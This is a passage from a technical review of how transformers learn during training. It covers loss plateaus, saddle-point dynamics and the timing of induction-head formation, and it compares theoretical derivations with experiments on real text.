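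Now suppose a model has several such pairs of weights, each learning a separate pattern. A pair whose gradient is half as strong grows half as fast and stalls for about twice as long. The loss therefore falls in a series of drops as the model learns the patterns, from strongest to weakest. Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because training moves from near one saddle point to near the next.

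The long stall depends on the optimiser. If every weight moves by 0.01 at each step, as a crude stand-in for Adam, the product reaches 0.1 after 31 steps when the weights start at 0.01 and after 32 steps when they start at 0.0001. The stall disappears, and the starting weights barely affect the timing.

### Gradual rank increase

The same argument applies to attention if its matrices are diagonal. Each diagonal entry of the query-key product is then one query weight times one key weight, and the value-output product has the same form. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) proved that such a transformer learns in stages when its initial weights are close enough to zero.

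The proof covers any network that depends on two lists of weights, $u$ and $v$, only through the products $u_i v_i$. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $u_i^2 - v_i^2$ never changes, so the two weights in a pair grow to nearly equal size. Each pair grows exponentially at its own rate. When the first pair becomes large, the loss drops and the network settles near a new stationary point while the remaining pairs keep growing. Each plateau lasts for a time proportional to $\ln(1/\alpha)$, and the duration of the drop after it doesn't depend on $\alpha$. In each stage, at most one head's query-key or value-output matrix gains rank, and its rank increases by at most one.

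Diagonal matrices are a severe restriction, since each entry of the head's input can interact only with the corresponding entry at another position. The theorem also excludes losses that a network can keep lowering by increasing its weights without limit, which can happen with cross-entropy.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues then dropped these assumptions and trained vision transformers on images and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, using Adam, cross-entropy and ordinary initial weights. They subtracted the initial query-key and value-output products from the later ones and measured the stable rank of the difference, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. For example, singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a stable rank of 1.5. The stable rank of the difference rose gradually during training but stayed low compared with that of the initial matrices. In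 a vision transformer, smaller initial weights led to a lower final stable rank.

The low rank persists with Adam and full matrices, which is encouraging for the theory. But a gradual rise in rank is a weaker result than the theorem's separate stages, each with its own plateau.

### Plateaus at simpler solutions

The two-weight model stalls before it has learned anything, whereas transformers trained on artificial text often stall after learning something useful. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) generated each training sequence as a Markov chain, with its own random bigram table and a vocabulary of only two or three tokens. Because the table changes every time, the model has to estimate it from the current sequence.

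In the sequence A B A B A A B A, five of the eight tokens are A, so a model that counts single tokens predicts A next. But a model that counts pairs predicts B, because the last token is A and B followed three of the four earlier As. Both strategies use counts from the current sequence, unlike the corpus-wide n-grams discussed earlier.

A two-layer attention-only transformer first gave all tokens equal probability, then based its predictions on single-token counts for a long time, and then switched quickly to pair counts. A one-layer model never made this switch. A larger version of the two-layer model, trained on text in which each token depended on the two before it, went through four stages.

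To explain the order, Edelman and colleagues reduced the model to a list of weights for how far back the first layer looks and a matrix the second layer uses to match tokens. They calculated two gradient steps, starting from equal weights. At the first step, the matching matrix starts to move towards the right solution, but the gradient for the first layer mostly favours the current token. Looking at the current token while matching everything equally is the single-token strategy. Looking one token back becomes dominant only at the second step.

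The calculation also predicts that the first layer should come to favour looking back one, three or five tokens, although only looking back one token is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in the full transformer shortly before its second drop in loss. This is much stronger evidence than a matching order of stages, since nobody would expect the pattern without the calculation. However, the reduced model spent little or no time at the single-token solution in their experiments, so it reproduces the order of the stages better than the plateau.

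The transformer learned much faster and had no long plateau when it was trained on data in which single-token counts gave no useful information. This was true even when it was tested on the original kind of data. Relying on single-token counts therefore seems to delay the better solution.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) gives a reason why training can stall at such a solution. Suppose that after the current token A, the next token is B with probability 0.9 if C came before A, and 0.1 if D did. If C and D are equally common, a model that sees only A should predict B with probability 0.5. Its prediction is 0.4 too low after C and 0.4 too high after D. For any weight whose effect on the prediction depends only on the current token, these errors cancel, so the average gradient is zero.

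A model is at a stationary point if it predicts correctly given the last few tokens and a small change to any weight affects the prediction in a way that depends only on those tokens. Varre and colleagues constructed weights that nearly satisfy this condition for every n-gram length up to the true length. The gradient at these weights vanishes only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights, because softmax attention can't otherwise ignore a token completely. In a run on 4-gram data, the plateaus lined up with the losses of predictors that use one, two and three tokens.

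This resembles the two-weight model because telling C from D requires one layer to fetch the earlier token and another to use it, and neither change helps much without the other. A zero gradient explains why training would stall at a given solution, but it doesn't guarantee that training reaches that solution or indicate how long the stall would last.

### How heads divide the work

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, followed individual attention heads through the stages. In their artificial text, the next token depended on the previous 12 tokens, which were divided into three groups of four with decreasing influence. One transformer layer with three heads could solve the task with one head for each group.

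By step 60, all three heads attended to the most influential group. By step 300 one had moved to the next group, and by step 1,000 each attended to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues also trained models given only the last 4 or 8 tokens. The full model's predictions came close to those of the 4-token model and then moved away, and later did the same with the 8-token model. The full model therefore passed through the solutions of simpler classes of model before reaching its own.

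For the proof, Yüksel and colleagues replaced the task with regression and assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and the patterns differ in strength. Under these assumptions, heads that start nearly identical stay close for at least a time that grows with the logarithm of one over their initial difference. When one head diverges from the rest, the others temporarily learn value matrices of opposite sign to cancel the error it introduces. They found the same cancellation in a transformer trained on the original task, which again supports the theory more strongly than a matching number of stages would.

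The other experiments also fit the saddle-point account. Smaller initial attention weights slowed learning. When the weights started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and the model learned only one pattern. When all three patterns were equally strong, the model learned one and then the other two together. Smaller training sets led to fewer stages.

The proofs rely on quite different idealisations:

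| Analysis | Model | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Boix-Adserà and colleagues | Any number of layers, but only attention trains | Diagonal matrices, vanishing initial weights, infinitely small steps, no two entries growing at the same rate |
| Edelman and colleagues | Two attention layers reduced to one matrix and one list of weights | No softmax, equal initial weights, a margin loss in place of cross-entropy, harder examples at the second step |
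| Varre and colleagues | Two attention layers whose outputs stay separate | First-layer attention by position only, a fixed value matrix in the second layer, infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights |
| Yüksel and colleagues | One attention layer with several heads | Regression, uncorrelated inputs, attention by position only, nearly identical heads, infinitely small steps |

None of them covers a transformer that trains all its parts with Adam on real text.

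### What the model does during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied plateaus experimentally in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, using Adam and ordinary initial weights. Their main model had one layer, one head and a feed-forward block. Its task was to copy the first of 16 numbers, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For an input beginning 5, 9, 14, the correct output begins 5, 14, 6.

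The model soon learned to copy the first number but stalled on the sums and began repeating itself. Gopalani and Hu measured this with the repetition frequency, the share of neighbouring output pairs that are equal. In the output 5, 5, 5, 2, for example, two of the three pairs are equal, so the frequency is 2/3. The model's repetition frequency was small at initialisation and rose to about 0.8 within 50 steps. The final vectors at different output positions (excluding the first) also became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Both measures then fell while the loss was still nearly flat, and the share of attention on the correct inputs rose, so the model was making progress that wasn't visible in the loss.

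The interventions suggest that attention was the bottleneck. Multiplying attention to the correct inputs by 10 from the start shortened the plateau and reduced the peak similarity to about 0.6, while dividing it by two or five prolonged the plateau. Copying the query, key and embedding weights from a finished model, freezing them and retraining the later layers from scratch eliminated the plateau. Copying the finished feed-forward block or embeddings instead left a clear plateau.

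This agrees with the derivations in which attention learns last. But the plateau appeared under Adam, and the two-weight model doesn't stall for long when all weights move equally fast. Small initial weights therefore can't be the whole explanation. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention learns so slowly on these tasks.

They then looked for the same signs in open language models, using 100 science questions and generating eight tokens for each. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 at initialisation and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were a single repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint, to about 0.43 at step 600. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a related change in Pythia-1.4B.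 The model's effective dimension drops sharply early in training and then recovers, and the boundary between two phases lies somewhere between steps 256 and 512.

A simpler explanation also fits, which is that the models have so far learned only word frequencies. Such a model makes nearly the same prediction in every context, so its final vectors can be nearly parallel, and it will repeat the most common token if it always picks the likeliest one. Pythia goes through a phase like this at about this point in training. The measurements show that models of up to 7 billion parameters pass through a similar degenerate state, but they don't show that the loss stalls there.

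### Fast, then slow

The loss of a large language model usually falls fastest near the beginning of training. It does not stall at first because normalisation brings the final vector to a standard size, which gives the readout a sizeable gradient from the first step. In the two-weight model, this is like starting with $b = 1$.

*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this pattern in GPT-2 models of 124 and 355 million parameters and LLaMA-style models of 0.5 and 2 billion. The smallest model's loss fell from about 10 to about 4 in the first 1,000 steps, then fell slowly. A model that knew only token frequencies would have a loss of about 7.6, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the smallest model must have learned much more than frequencies in the fast phase.

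Zhang and colleagues divided each weight matrix's singular values by their sum and tracked how much these normalised values changed at each step. The change peaked at about 0.01 early on and settled near 0.0001 at around step 1,000, just as the loss began to fall more slowly. The individual weights kept changing for much longer.

Their explanation is that weights grow during training, so a step of a given size changes a large matrix proportionally less. For a one-layer, one-head transformer that starts with small weights, they prove that the change per step eventually falls below a bound proportional to $\eta / \|W\|$ and that this limits how fast the loss can fall. But they assume that every weight matrix keeps growing and, for the slow phase, that the correct answer already has the highest logit at every position. Language can't meet the second condition, because the same context can have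 several continuations and only one can have the highest logit.

The experiments also make it hard to argue that the settled singular values cause the slowdown. Muon, a newer optimiser, lowered the loss faster than Adam even though the singular-value distribution changed about a tenth as much per step. Weight decay made the distribution change more and gave a lower final loss, but cutting the learning rate also lowered the loss while making the distribution change less. Zhang and colleagues treat the measure as a sign that the slow phase has begun, not as a gauge of performance.

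Large learning rates can also produce a plateau early in training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) found that the loss falls quickly and then reliably flattens around the end of warmup. The paper attributes this to instability. Training begins in a sharply curved region of the loss, where large steps overshoot, and later moves to a flatter region.

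Changing the learning rate should help to distinguish a plateau caused by overshooting from one caused by a saddle point. In the two-weight model, halving the learning rate doubles the length of the saddle plateau in steps. A plateau caused by overshooting should instead shrink or vanish. A plateau in a real model is therefore weak evidence for saddle-to-saddle dynamics until someone has repeated the run with a lower learning rate.

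### Many small drops in a smooth curve

Learning can be sudden even when the loss curve is smooth, because the loss is an average over many different predictions. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that networks learn many discrete skills, which it calls quanta. According to the summary in *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which quanta are needed falls off as a power law.

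A numerical example shows how such drops can add up to a smooth curve. Suppose that skill number $k$ is needed $1/k^2$ times as often as the first, and that learning it lowers the average loss by $1/k^2$ nats. Rarer skills take longer to learn, so suppose also that the model learns skill $k$ all at once at step $100k^2$.

| Step | Skills learned | Loss still to be removed (nats) | Size of the next drop (nats) |
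|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.645 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.284 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.095 | 0.008 |
| 100,000 | 31 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

The first few drops would be obvious on a plot. By step 100,000, the next drop removes only about 3% of the remaining loss, and ordinary noise between batches could easily hide it. From step 10,000 to step 1,000,000, the remaining loss falls roughly tenfold, close to a smooth power law, even though no skill was learned gradually. The loss on a token that depends only on skill 32 would still fall suddenly, at step 102,400.

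Gradual learning of every skill could give the same total curve, so the example shows only that sudden drops are possible. To distinguish gradual from sudden learning, researchers have to look at the loss on individual tokens. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* calls a token monogenic if its loss depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. In language models, the loss on most tokens improved at several scales, but on some it fell in a single sharp transition. These comparisons are across scales, so they don't directly show sudden drops within one training run.

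A fair test would choose groups of tokens in advance, because a few sharp loss curves are easy to find among millions of noisy ones. Researchers could make one skill rarer in the training data and check whether its loss drops later, by about the predicted amount, while the timing for other skills stays the same. They would need closely spaced checkpoints to time the drops. Even then, a negative result might not be conclusive. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) points out that when a model learns many subtasks in parallel, even a monogenic prediction, which depends on a single subtask, can improve smoothly.

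*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) has come closest to such a test. Its method, POLCA, splits the loss by example and by direction in weight space, using the directions in which the overall loss curves most. Over a short interval, the change in an example's loss is roughly its gradient multiplied by the weight change, summed over all directions. POLCA records each chosen direction's contribution, with a correction for curvature, and groups examples whose contributions change at similar times.

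In the first experiment, a 9-million-parameter transformer was trained to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the additions that required carrying a one. In the purest group for carrying, only 51% of the examples needed a carry, compared with 97% with POLCA. About 36% of POLCA's groups changed most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened. None of the ordinary-loss groups did.

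In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions examined had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause.

These results support the idea of hidden drops, but Kangaslahti and colleagues define a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a fairly gradual curve has such a point. They also discarded examples whose loss rose along a direction, which removed about half of the examples on average. The method is also hard to apply to large models because their saved checkpoints can be too far apart. The researchers measured the arithmetic model every 20 steps, while Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

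### A sudden drop on real text

In BERT, one drop is large enough to see in the total loss. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained the 12-layer base version on books and Wikipedia, and the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 with every random seed.

Two changes took place during this fall. First, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues measured this by checking how often the attention pattern linked a word to the same word as a grammatical analysis would. This score jumped and then levelled off while the loss was still falling. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The jumps remained under continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring of answers didn't cause them.

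To test whether the grammatical attention was necessary, the researchers added a penalty for it to the loss. The model then failed to acquire the more complex grammatical abilities. Grammatically related words are often close together, so the penalty may also have hurt the model by discouraging attention to nearby words that are useful for other reasons. But the order of events and the effect of the penalty both suggest that the attention pattern had to form before the abilities could appear, much as in Gopalani and Hu's small transformers.

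The penalty also made the sudden drop in the loss come earlier, at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues think the model was learning a different strategy, one that grammatical attention normally crowds out. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at step 100,000, though the advantage faded in longer runs. The learning-rate schedule was the same throughout, so instability at the end of warmup can't by itself explain when the drop came. The timing depended on which attention patterns the model could learn, as one would expect from the theories of plateaus, but none of them predicts that BERT's drop would come at step 20,000 without the penalty.

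## When induction heads form

Ordinary language models also go through a sudden change involving attention early in training, when some of their heads become induction heads. Theorists have derived how long this should take in a simplified transformer, and other researchers have measured how long it takes on real text, so the predicted and observed times can be compared.

### Copying with two layers

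Suppose that a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, and that each name is one token. Two heads in different layers can work together to predict "Curie":

1. At "Curie", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and adds information about "Marie" to the vector there.
2. At the second "Marie", a head in a later layer looks for a position whose previous token was "Marie". It attends to "Curie" and raises that token's logit.

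The second head is the induction head. It depends on the first because the vector at "Curie" starts out with no information about "Marie".

An induction head can predict any pair of tokens that has already occurred in the text, while a bigram table can only predict pairs that were common in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested for induction heads using random tokens repeated in the same order. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that following token's logit.

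They also measured in-context learning in a broad sense, as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in models with at least two layers, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

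The changes in individual predictions fit the mechanism. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" when the phrase had appeared earlier. They became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Olsson and colleagues tested whether the two-layer requirement mattered by changing the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous position's key. This gives a head information that an earlier layer would otherwise have to supply. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. The experiment strongly supports the mechanism in small models. The large models had only 15 checkpoints per run, so the match in timing is weaker evidence there.

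### From a full set of weights to three numbers

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to a task that needs little beyond this mechanism. The model receives $N$ pairs, each with an item and its label, followed by one of the items again, and must produce that item's label. The items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so the model can't memorise the pairings. Each item and its label also have related position vectors, which the first layer can use to connect them.

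The model has two attention layers with one head each, merged query-key matrices, no value matrices and no feed-forward blocks. It appends each layer's output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so different signals never overlap. The loss is the squared error at the last position only. For vectors with $D$ entries, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 when $D = 64$.

Muşat and colleagues proved that training can move these weights in only 19 directions, whatever the size of the model. The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors in the same way doesn't change how likely any data set is, so it doesn't change the average gradient. The only matrices that stay the same under every rotation are multiples of the identity, so a single number describes a block of weights that compares items with items. By similar arguments, the other blocks either stay at zero or need only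 one or two numbers. In total, there are 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the readout.

This result covers all of training, whereas Im and colleagues' formulas hold for a limited number of steps. But it requires weights that start at zero, exact gradients over unlimited data, and perfectly symmetric inputs. Real words aren't symmetric, since some are far more common than others and some have related meanings.

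When the researchers trained the model, only three of the 19 numbers became large:

- $\alpha$ determines how strongly each label attends to its own item in the first layer.
- $\beta$ determines how strongly the final item attends, in the second layer, to positions where the first layer has retrieved the same item.
- $\gamma$ determines how strongly the readout copies what the second layer retrieves.

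Together they form an induction head. Muşat and colleagues note that these three correspond to the three parameters in Reddy's earlier model of an induction head, which sets the attention scores directly. They add an explanation of why gradient descent would arrive at these parameters. Training only these three numbers gave almost the same loss curve as training all the weights, except that the loss dropped slightly sooner.

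### Why the time grows as the square of the context

To work out the timing, Muşat and colleagues let only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ change and made the steps infinitely small. They also assumed that all the input vectors are perpendicular and that the final item always comes from the last pair. They counted a number as having emerged once it reached one half. Under these assumptions, they proved that $\gamma$ always emerges first, after a time proportional to $N$. Then $\beta$ emerges, followed by $\alpha$, both after times proportional to $N^2$.

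The powers of $N$ arise because the correct token gets little attention at the start. Attention is initially uniform over about $2N$ tokens, so each token gets a weight of about $1/(2N)$.

The readout can begin learning immediately, because even a uniform average contains the correct label. But the label makes up only $1/2N$ of that average, so the gradient for $\gamma$ is of order $1/N$.

Increasing $\beta$ helps only if the second layer can identify the correct label's position. The first layer's output at that position includes the right item, again with a weight of about $1/2N$. The second layer's attention to that position is also about $1/2N$. The gradient contains the product of these two weights, so it is of order $1/N^2$.

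Increasing $\alpha$ strengthens the trace, but the trace affects the output only as much as the second layer uses it. The gradient for $\alpha$ therefore contains $\beta$ as an extra factor and is close to zero until $\beta$ has grown.

A rough calculation for large $N$ also gives the constants. If a dot means the rate of change, and time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, then while attention is still spread out,

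$$\dot\gamma \approx \frac{1-\gamma}{N}, \qquad \dot\beta \approx \frac{\gamma\, e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \dot\alpha \approx \frac{\beta\gamma\, e^{\alpha}}{2N^2} .$$

The factor $e^\alpha$ comes from the softmax and makes the growth accelerate. Solving these equations gives the following approximate times:

| Pairs in the context | $\gamma$ reaches ½ | $\beta$ reaches ½ | $\alpha$ reaches ½ | Attention becomes concentrated |
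|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 2,400 | 4,300 | 6,300 |
| 100 | 69 | 9,600 | 17,100 | 25,100 |
| 200 | 139 | 38,400 | 68,400 | 100,300 |

The last column matters because a head can count as emerged before it does anything useful. With 100 pairs and $\alpha = \frac12$, a label gives its item about 0.8% of its attention when the head emerges, up from 0.5% at the start. The head starts to work when the accelerating growth takes over, at about $2.5N^2$, so doubling the context still quadruples the wait.

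The order agrees with the derivations in which the readout learns before attention, but it is harder to compare with the order in real models. Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model developed heads that attend to the previous token before it developed induction heads, whereas in the simplified model the second layer's $\beta$ emerges before the first layer's $\alpha$. But Hoogland and colleagues looked at attention patterns, and in the simplified model the second layer's attention can't become concentrated until the first layer's does, even though its weight starts growing earlier. Attending to the previous token also helps predict real text in other ways, such as by predicting three-word phrases. A fair test of the predicted order would need to track the matrices themselves.

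### A formula fitted to real text

Aoyama and colleagues measured when induction heads form during training. They trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, using batches of 4 to 512 sequences and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. They also studied some models of 125 and 350 million parameters and six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion. In each run they tracked the highest score that any head got for attending to the correct token in a repeated random sequence. They fitted three straight segments to this curve and defined emergence as the end of the first, flat segment, which is when the score begins to rise and the head is not yet fully formed.

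Contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never produced induction heads. For the other 35 models, the number of updates before emergence was approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ the number of tokens in each. Multiplying by $BC$ gives the number of training tokens, $e^{13.26} B^{0.63} C^{0.38}$.

The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed timing is for timing measured in tokens. This makes the fit look somewhat better than it is, because the predicted and observed token counts both contain the known factor $BC$, which varies greatly between runs. When the researchers measured timing in updates instead, they fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and predicted the rest. The formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, which is still very good for one with two inputs.

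Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads emerged. The 95% confidence interval for its exponent ran from about −0.13 to 0.125. At these limits, the largest model, nearly 140 times the size of the smallest, would need about half or nearly twice as many updates. A large effect is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. The emergence times Muşat and colleagues calculated don't depend on the length of the vectors either, which agrees with the fit as far as width is concerned, but their calculation doesn't cover additional layers.

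### Opposite effects of a longer context

On context length, the derivation and the fitted formula disagree about the direction of the effect.

| Change | Updates in the simplified model | Updates in the fitted formula | Tokens in the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the context | 4 times as many | 35% fewer | 30% more |
| Double the number of sequences per batch | no change | 23% fewer | 55% more |
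| Double the context, halve the number of sequences | 4 times as many | 16% fewer | 16% fewer |

In the fitted formula, the number of training tokens increases with context length, but this still doesn't match the derivation. The derivation predicts the number of steps, and even the increase in tokens is much smaller than the increase it predicts.

The 35% figure is an average, and the effect of doubling the context shrinks as the context gets longer. Aoyama and colleagues repeated some of the runs with three random seeds. With 16 sequences per batch, emergence took about 20,300 updates for a context of 64 tokens, 6,700 for 256, 3,200 for 1,024 and 2,900 for 2,048. The number of updates therefore fell by around 42% per doubling between 64 and 256 tokens, 31% between 256 and 1,024, and 11% between 1,024 and 2,048. In further runs with 128 sequences per batch and contexts of up to 4,096, there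 were signs that the longest contexts delayed emergence. The researchers suggest that the formula may hold only until a longer context stops helping.

For Pythia, with $B = 1{,}024$ and $C = 2{,}048$, the formula gives

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{13.0 \times 113} \approx 390$$

updates, or about 0.8 billion tokens. This isn't an independent prediction, since Pythia models were among those used for the fit. All six also share the same batch and context size, so they show little about how timing varies at that scale.

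Other measurements of Pythia suggest that most of the rise comes later. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) measured the ratio between the attention each head of Pythia-1B gave the right token and the attention it gave other positions. The head that ended training as the best induction head had a ratio of only 3.9 at step 512. At step 1,000, the best head had a ratio of 125. These results are compatible with a rise that begins around step 390, but Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 256 and 512 that could confirm it.

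Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, placed the emergence window at steps 1,400 to 1,500 in small Pythia models. They may have measured a later part of the same rise, or induction heads may take longer to form in the smallest models, some of which are smaller than any in Aoyama and colleagues' data. Either way, a claim such as "induction heads form at step 390" needs a definition of formation.

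### Three things that change with the context

Aoyama and colleagues explain the disagreement by pointing out that, in ordinary training, a longer context increases the number of tokens per update, contains more repeated pairs of tokens, and makes retrieval harder by adding distance and distractions. The simplified model includes only the last of these effects.

More tokens per update should make the gradient less noisy, but Muşat and colleagues' model can't benefit from this because it already uses exact gradients. The third row of the table above keeps the number of tokens per update the same, so it would isolate the effects of extra repetition and harder retrieval if more sequences and longer contexts reduced noise equally well. The fitted formula still gives a saving of 16% there, which would mean that extra repetition slightly outweighs harder retrieval. However, refitting the formula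 to the runs with three seeds reduces this saving to about 8%, so the two effects seem to nearly cancel out.

Longer passages contain much more repetition. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, about 17% of tokens in a 64-token passage repeat an earlier token, and about 7% of those repeats are followed by the same token as before. In a 1,024-token passage, the figures are 46% and 14%. An induction head would therefore be right at about 6% of positions in the longer passage, compared with about 1% in the shorter one.

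Yet repetition may affect the speed of the rise more than its starting point. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of passages with repeated pairs while keeping the batch and context fixed, more repetition made the rise steeper. The rise also tended to start earlier, but this effect wasn't statistically significant. Chen, Luo and Pan found a clearer effect on timing when they changed the training data of Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Many of the passages they identified as contributing most to induction heads were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML. Removing these passages, at most a tenth of the data, delayed or suppressed the heads, while duplicating them sped up their formation. Random changes of the same size had little effect. All the models ended up with similar scores, so the passages mainly affected when the heads formed.

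There is another difference, which concerns where the model gets its training signal. Muşat and colleagues score only the last position, where attention is spread over the full context. A language model predicts a token at every position, and near the beginning of a passage there are few tokens to choose from. If the gradient for $\beta$ after $n$ pairs is proportional to $1/n^2$, its average over all positions is

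$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n^2} \approx \frac{1.64}{N} .$$

The time would then grow roughly in proportion to $N$ instead of $N^2$, even with exact gradients and no extra repetition. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) makes the same distinction between the two kinds of training. It predicts, and confirms in experiments, that the transition time for its own task is proportional to $N/\log N$ when the model isn't trained on every position, so even simplified models don't all show quadratic growth.

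### Harder retrieval on its own

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied a task that isolates the difficulty of retrieval much better than ordinary text does. They began with a single attention layer that must find one relevant token among $T$ and apply a fixed linear transformation to it. Their equations have the same structure as Muşat and colleagues'. The relevant token starts with an attention weight of $1/T$, the transformation has to be partly learned before attention gets a useful gradient, and then each speeds up learning of the other. For vectors with $d$ entries, the plateau lasts about $\sqrt{d}\,T$, up to a logarithmic factor. Repeating the relevant token in the sequence divides this time by the number of appearances.

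They then trained ordinary small transformers, with feed-forward blocks, normalisation and Adam, on associative recall. This is nearly the same task as Muşat and colleagues', but with tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The number of steps needed to reach 5% accuracy was approximately

$$0.55\, N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\, N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25},$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the number of pairs therefore made the plateau about 4.8 times as long. This is close to the factor of 4 in the simplified model and a long way from the 35% reduction on real text.

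Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is high because the model has to learn two attention patterns together, and each adds to the exponent. Muşat and colleagues give the same reason in more detail. In their derivation, each untrained attention layer contributes a factor of $1/N$ to the gradient for $\beta$. In the small transformers, the two layers learned their patterns at the same time and the loss dropped only once. This is compatible with the derivation, in which $\beta$ and $\alpha$ grow one after the other but attention becomes concentrated in both layers at almost the same time.

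It is somewhat surprising that the exponent stays so high under Adam. If Adam moved every weight equally fast, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ would all reach one half after the same number of steps, whatever the context length. A likely reason is that, with finite batches, the gradient size Adam divides by includes random variation between examples. A signal proportional to $1/N^2$ can be much smaller than this variation, and then the weight still moves slowly on average. This would also help explain why larger batches lead to earlier induction heads on real text. Zucchet and colleagues found that SGD was even slower on the linear task and depended more on the task's difficulty.

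Repeating the relevant pair within the context made recall emerge up to four times sooner. With too much repetition, however, the model could succeed by choosing the most frequent value, and it failed when tested without repeats. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) also found, on another synthetic retrieval task, that harder settings led to later and more gradual transitions. Models with 2 to 32 layers all developed the two-part mechanism, and one-layer models never solved the task.

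### What a decisive experiment would vary

The two-layer mechanism holds up well, and so does the explanation of why it is slow to learn when retrieval is the main difficulty. That explanation also applies to ordinary small transformers trained with Adam. The square law fails as a prediction for language models, because in real text two other things change along with the context length, and every passage provides easier examples near its start.

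The three-number model also can't predict which heads will do the copying. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) follows a three-layer transformer in which three induction mechanisms compete, and tracks which one wins for each of 12 random seeds. In larger models, the heads that do the copying can also change during training. In three models with a billion active parameters, Xu compared the induction heads that first formed with those at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads in the two sets combined were in both.

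To separate the effects of context length, researchers could train on sequences made of two neighbouring passages from the same document, with unrelated filler text between them. They would compute the loss only on the second passage and choose filler that shares few tokens with it. Longer filler would then make retrieval harder without changing the number of scored tokens or useful repeats. If the theory is right about retrieval, induction heads should take more updates to form as the filler gets longer. In separate runs, they could change only the number of sequences per batch, or only the share of repeated pairs. All runs should use the same learning-rate schedule, measured in updates. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, warmup took up 1% of training, so it lasted for fewer updates when each update contained more tokens.

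Olsson and colleagues' modified keys would allow a sharper test. They give the second head information about the previous token from the start, which removes one of the two factors of $1/N$. With exact gradients and a loss on the last position only, the formation time should then grow as $N$ instead of $N^2$. In Zucchet and colleagues' recall task, the same modification should lower the exponent from 2.25 to about 1.25.

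## Which features are learned first

A language model learns topics, word classes and rules of grammar as well as copying. Theorists have made three predictions about the order: strong correlations come before weak ones, frequent items before rare ones, and simple patterns before complex ones.

The three orders often match on real text, but they can differ. For example, "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", so the link is simple and very reliable, yet both words are rare. Words about sport tend to appear near each other, and although the link between any two of them may be weak, hundreds of words share this pattern.

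### Strong correlations first

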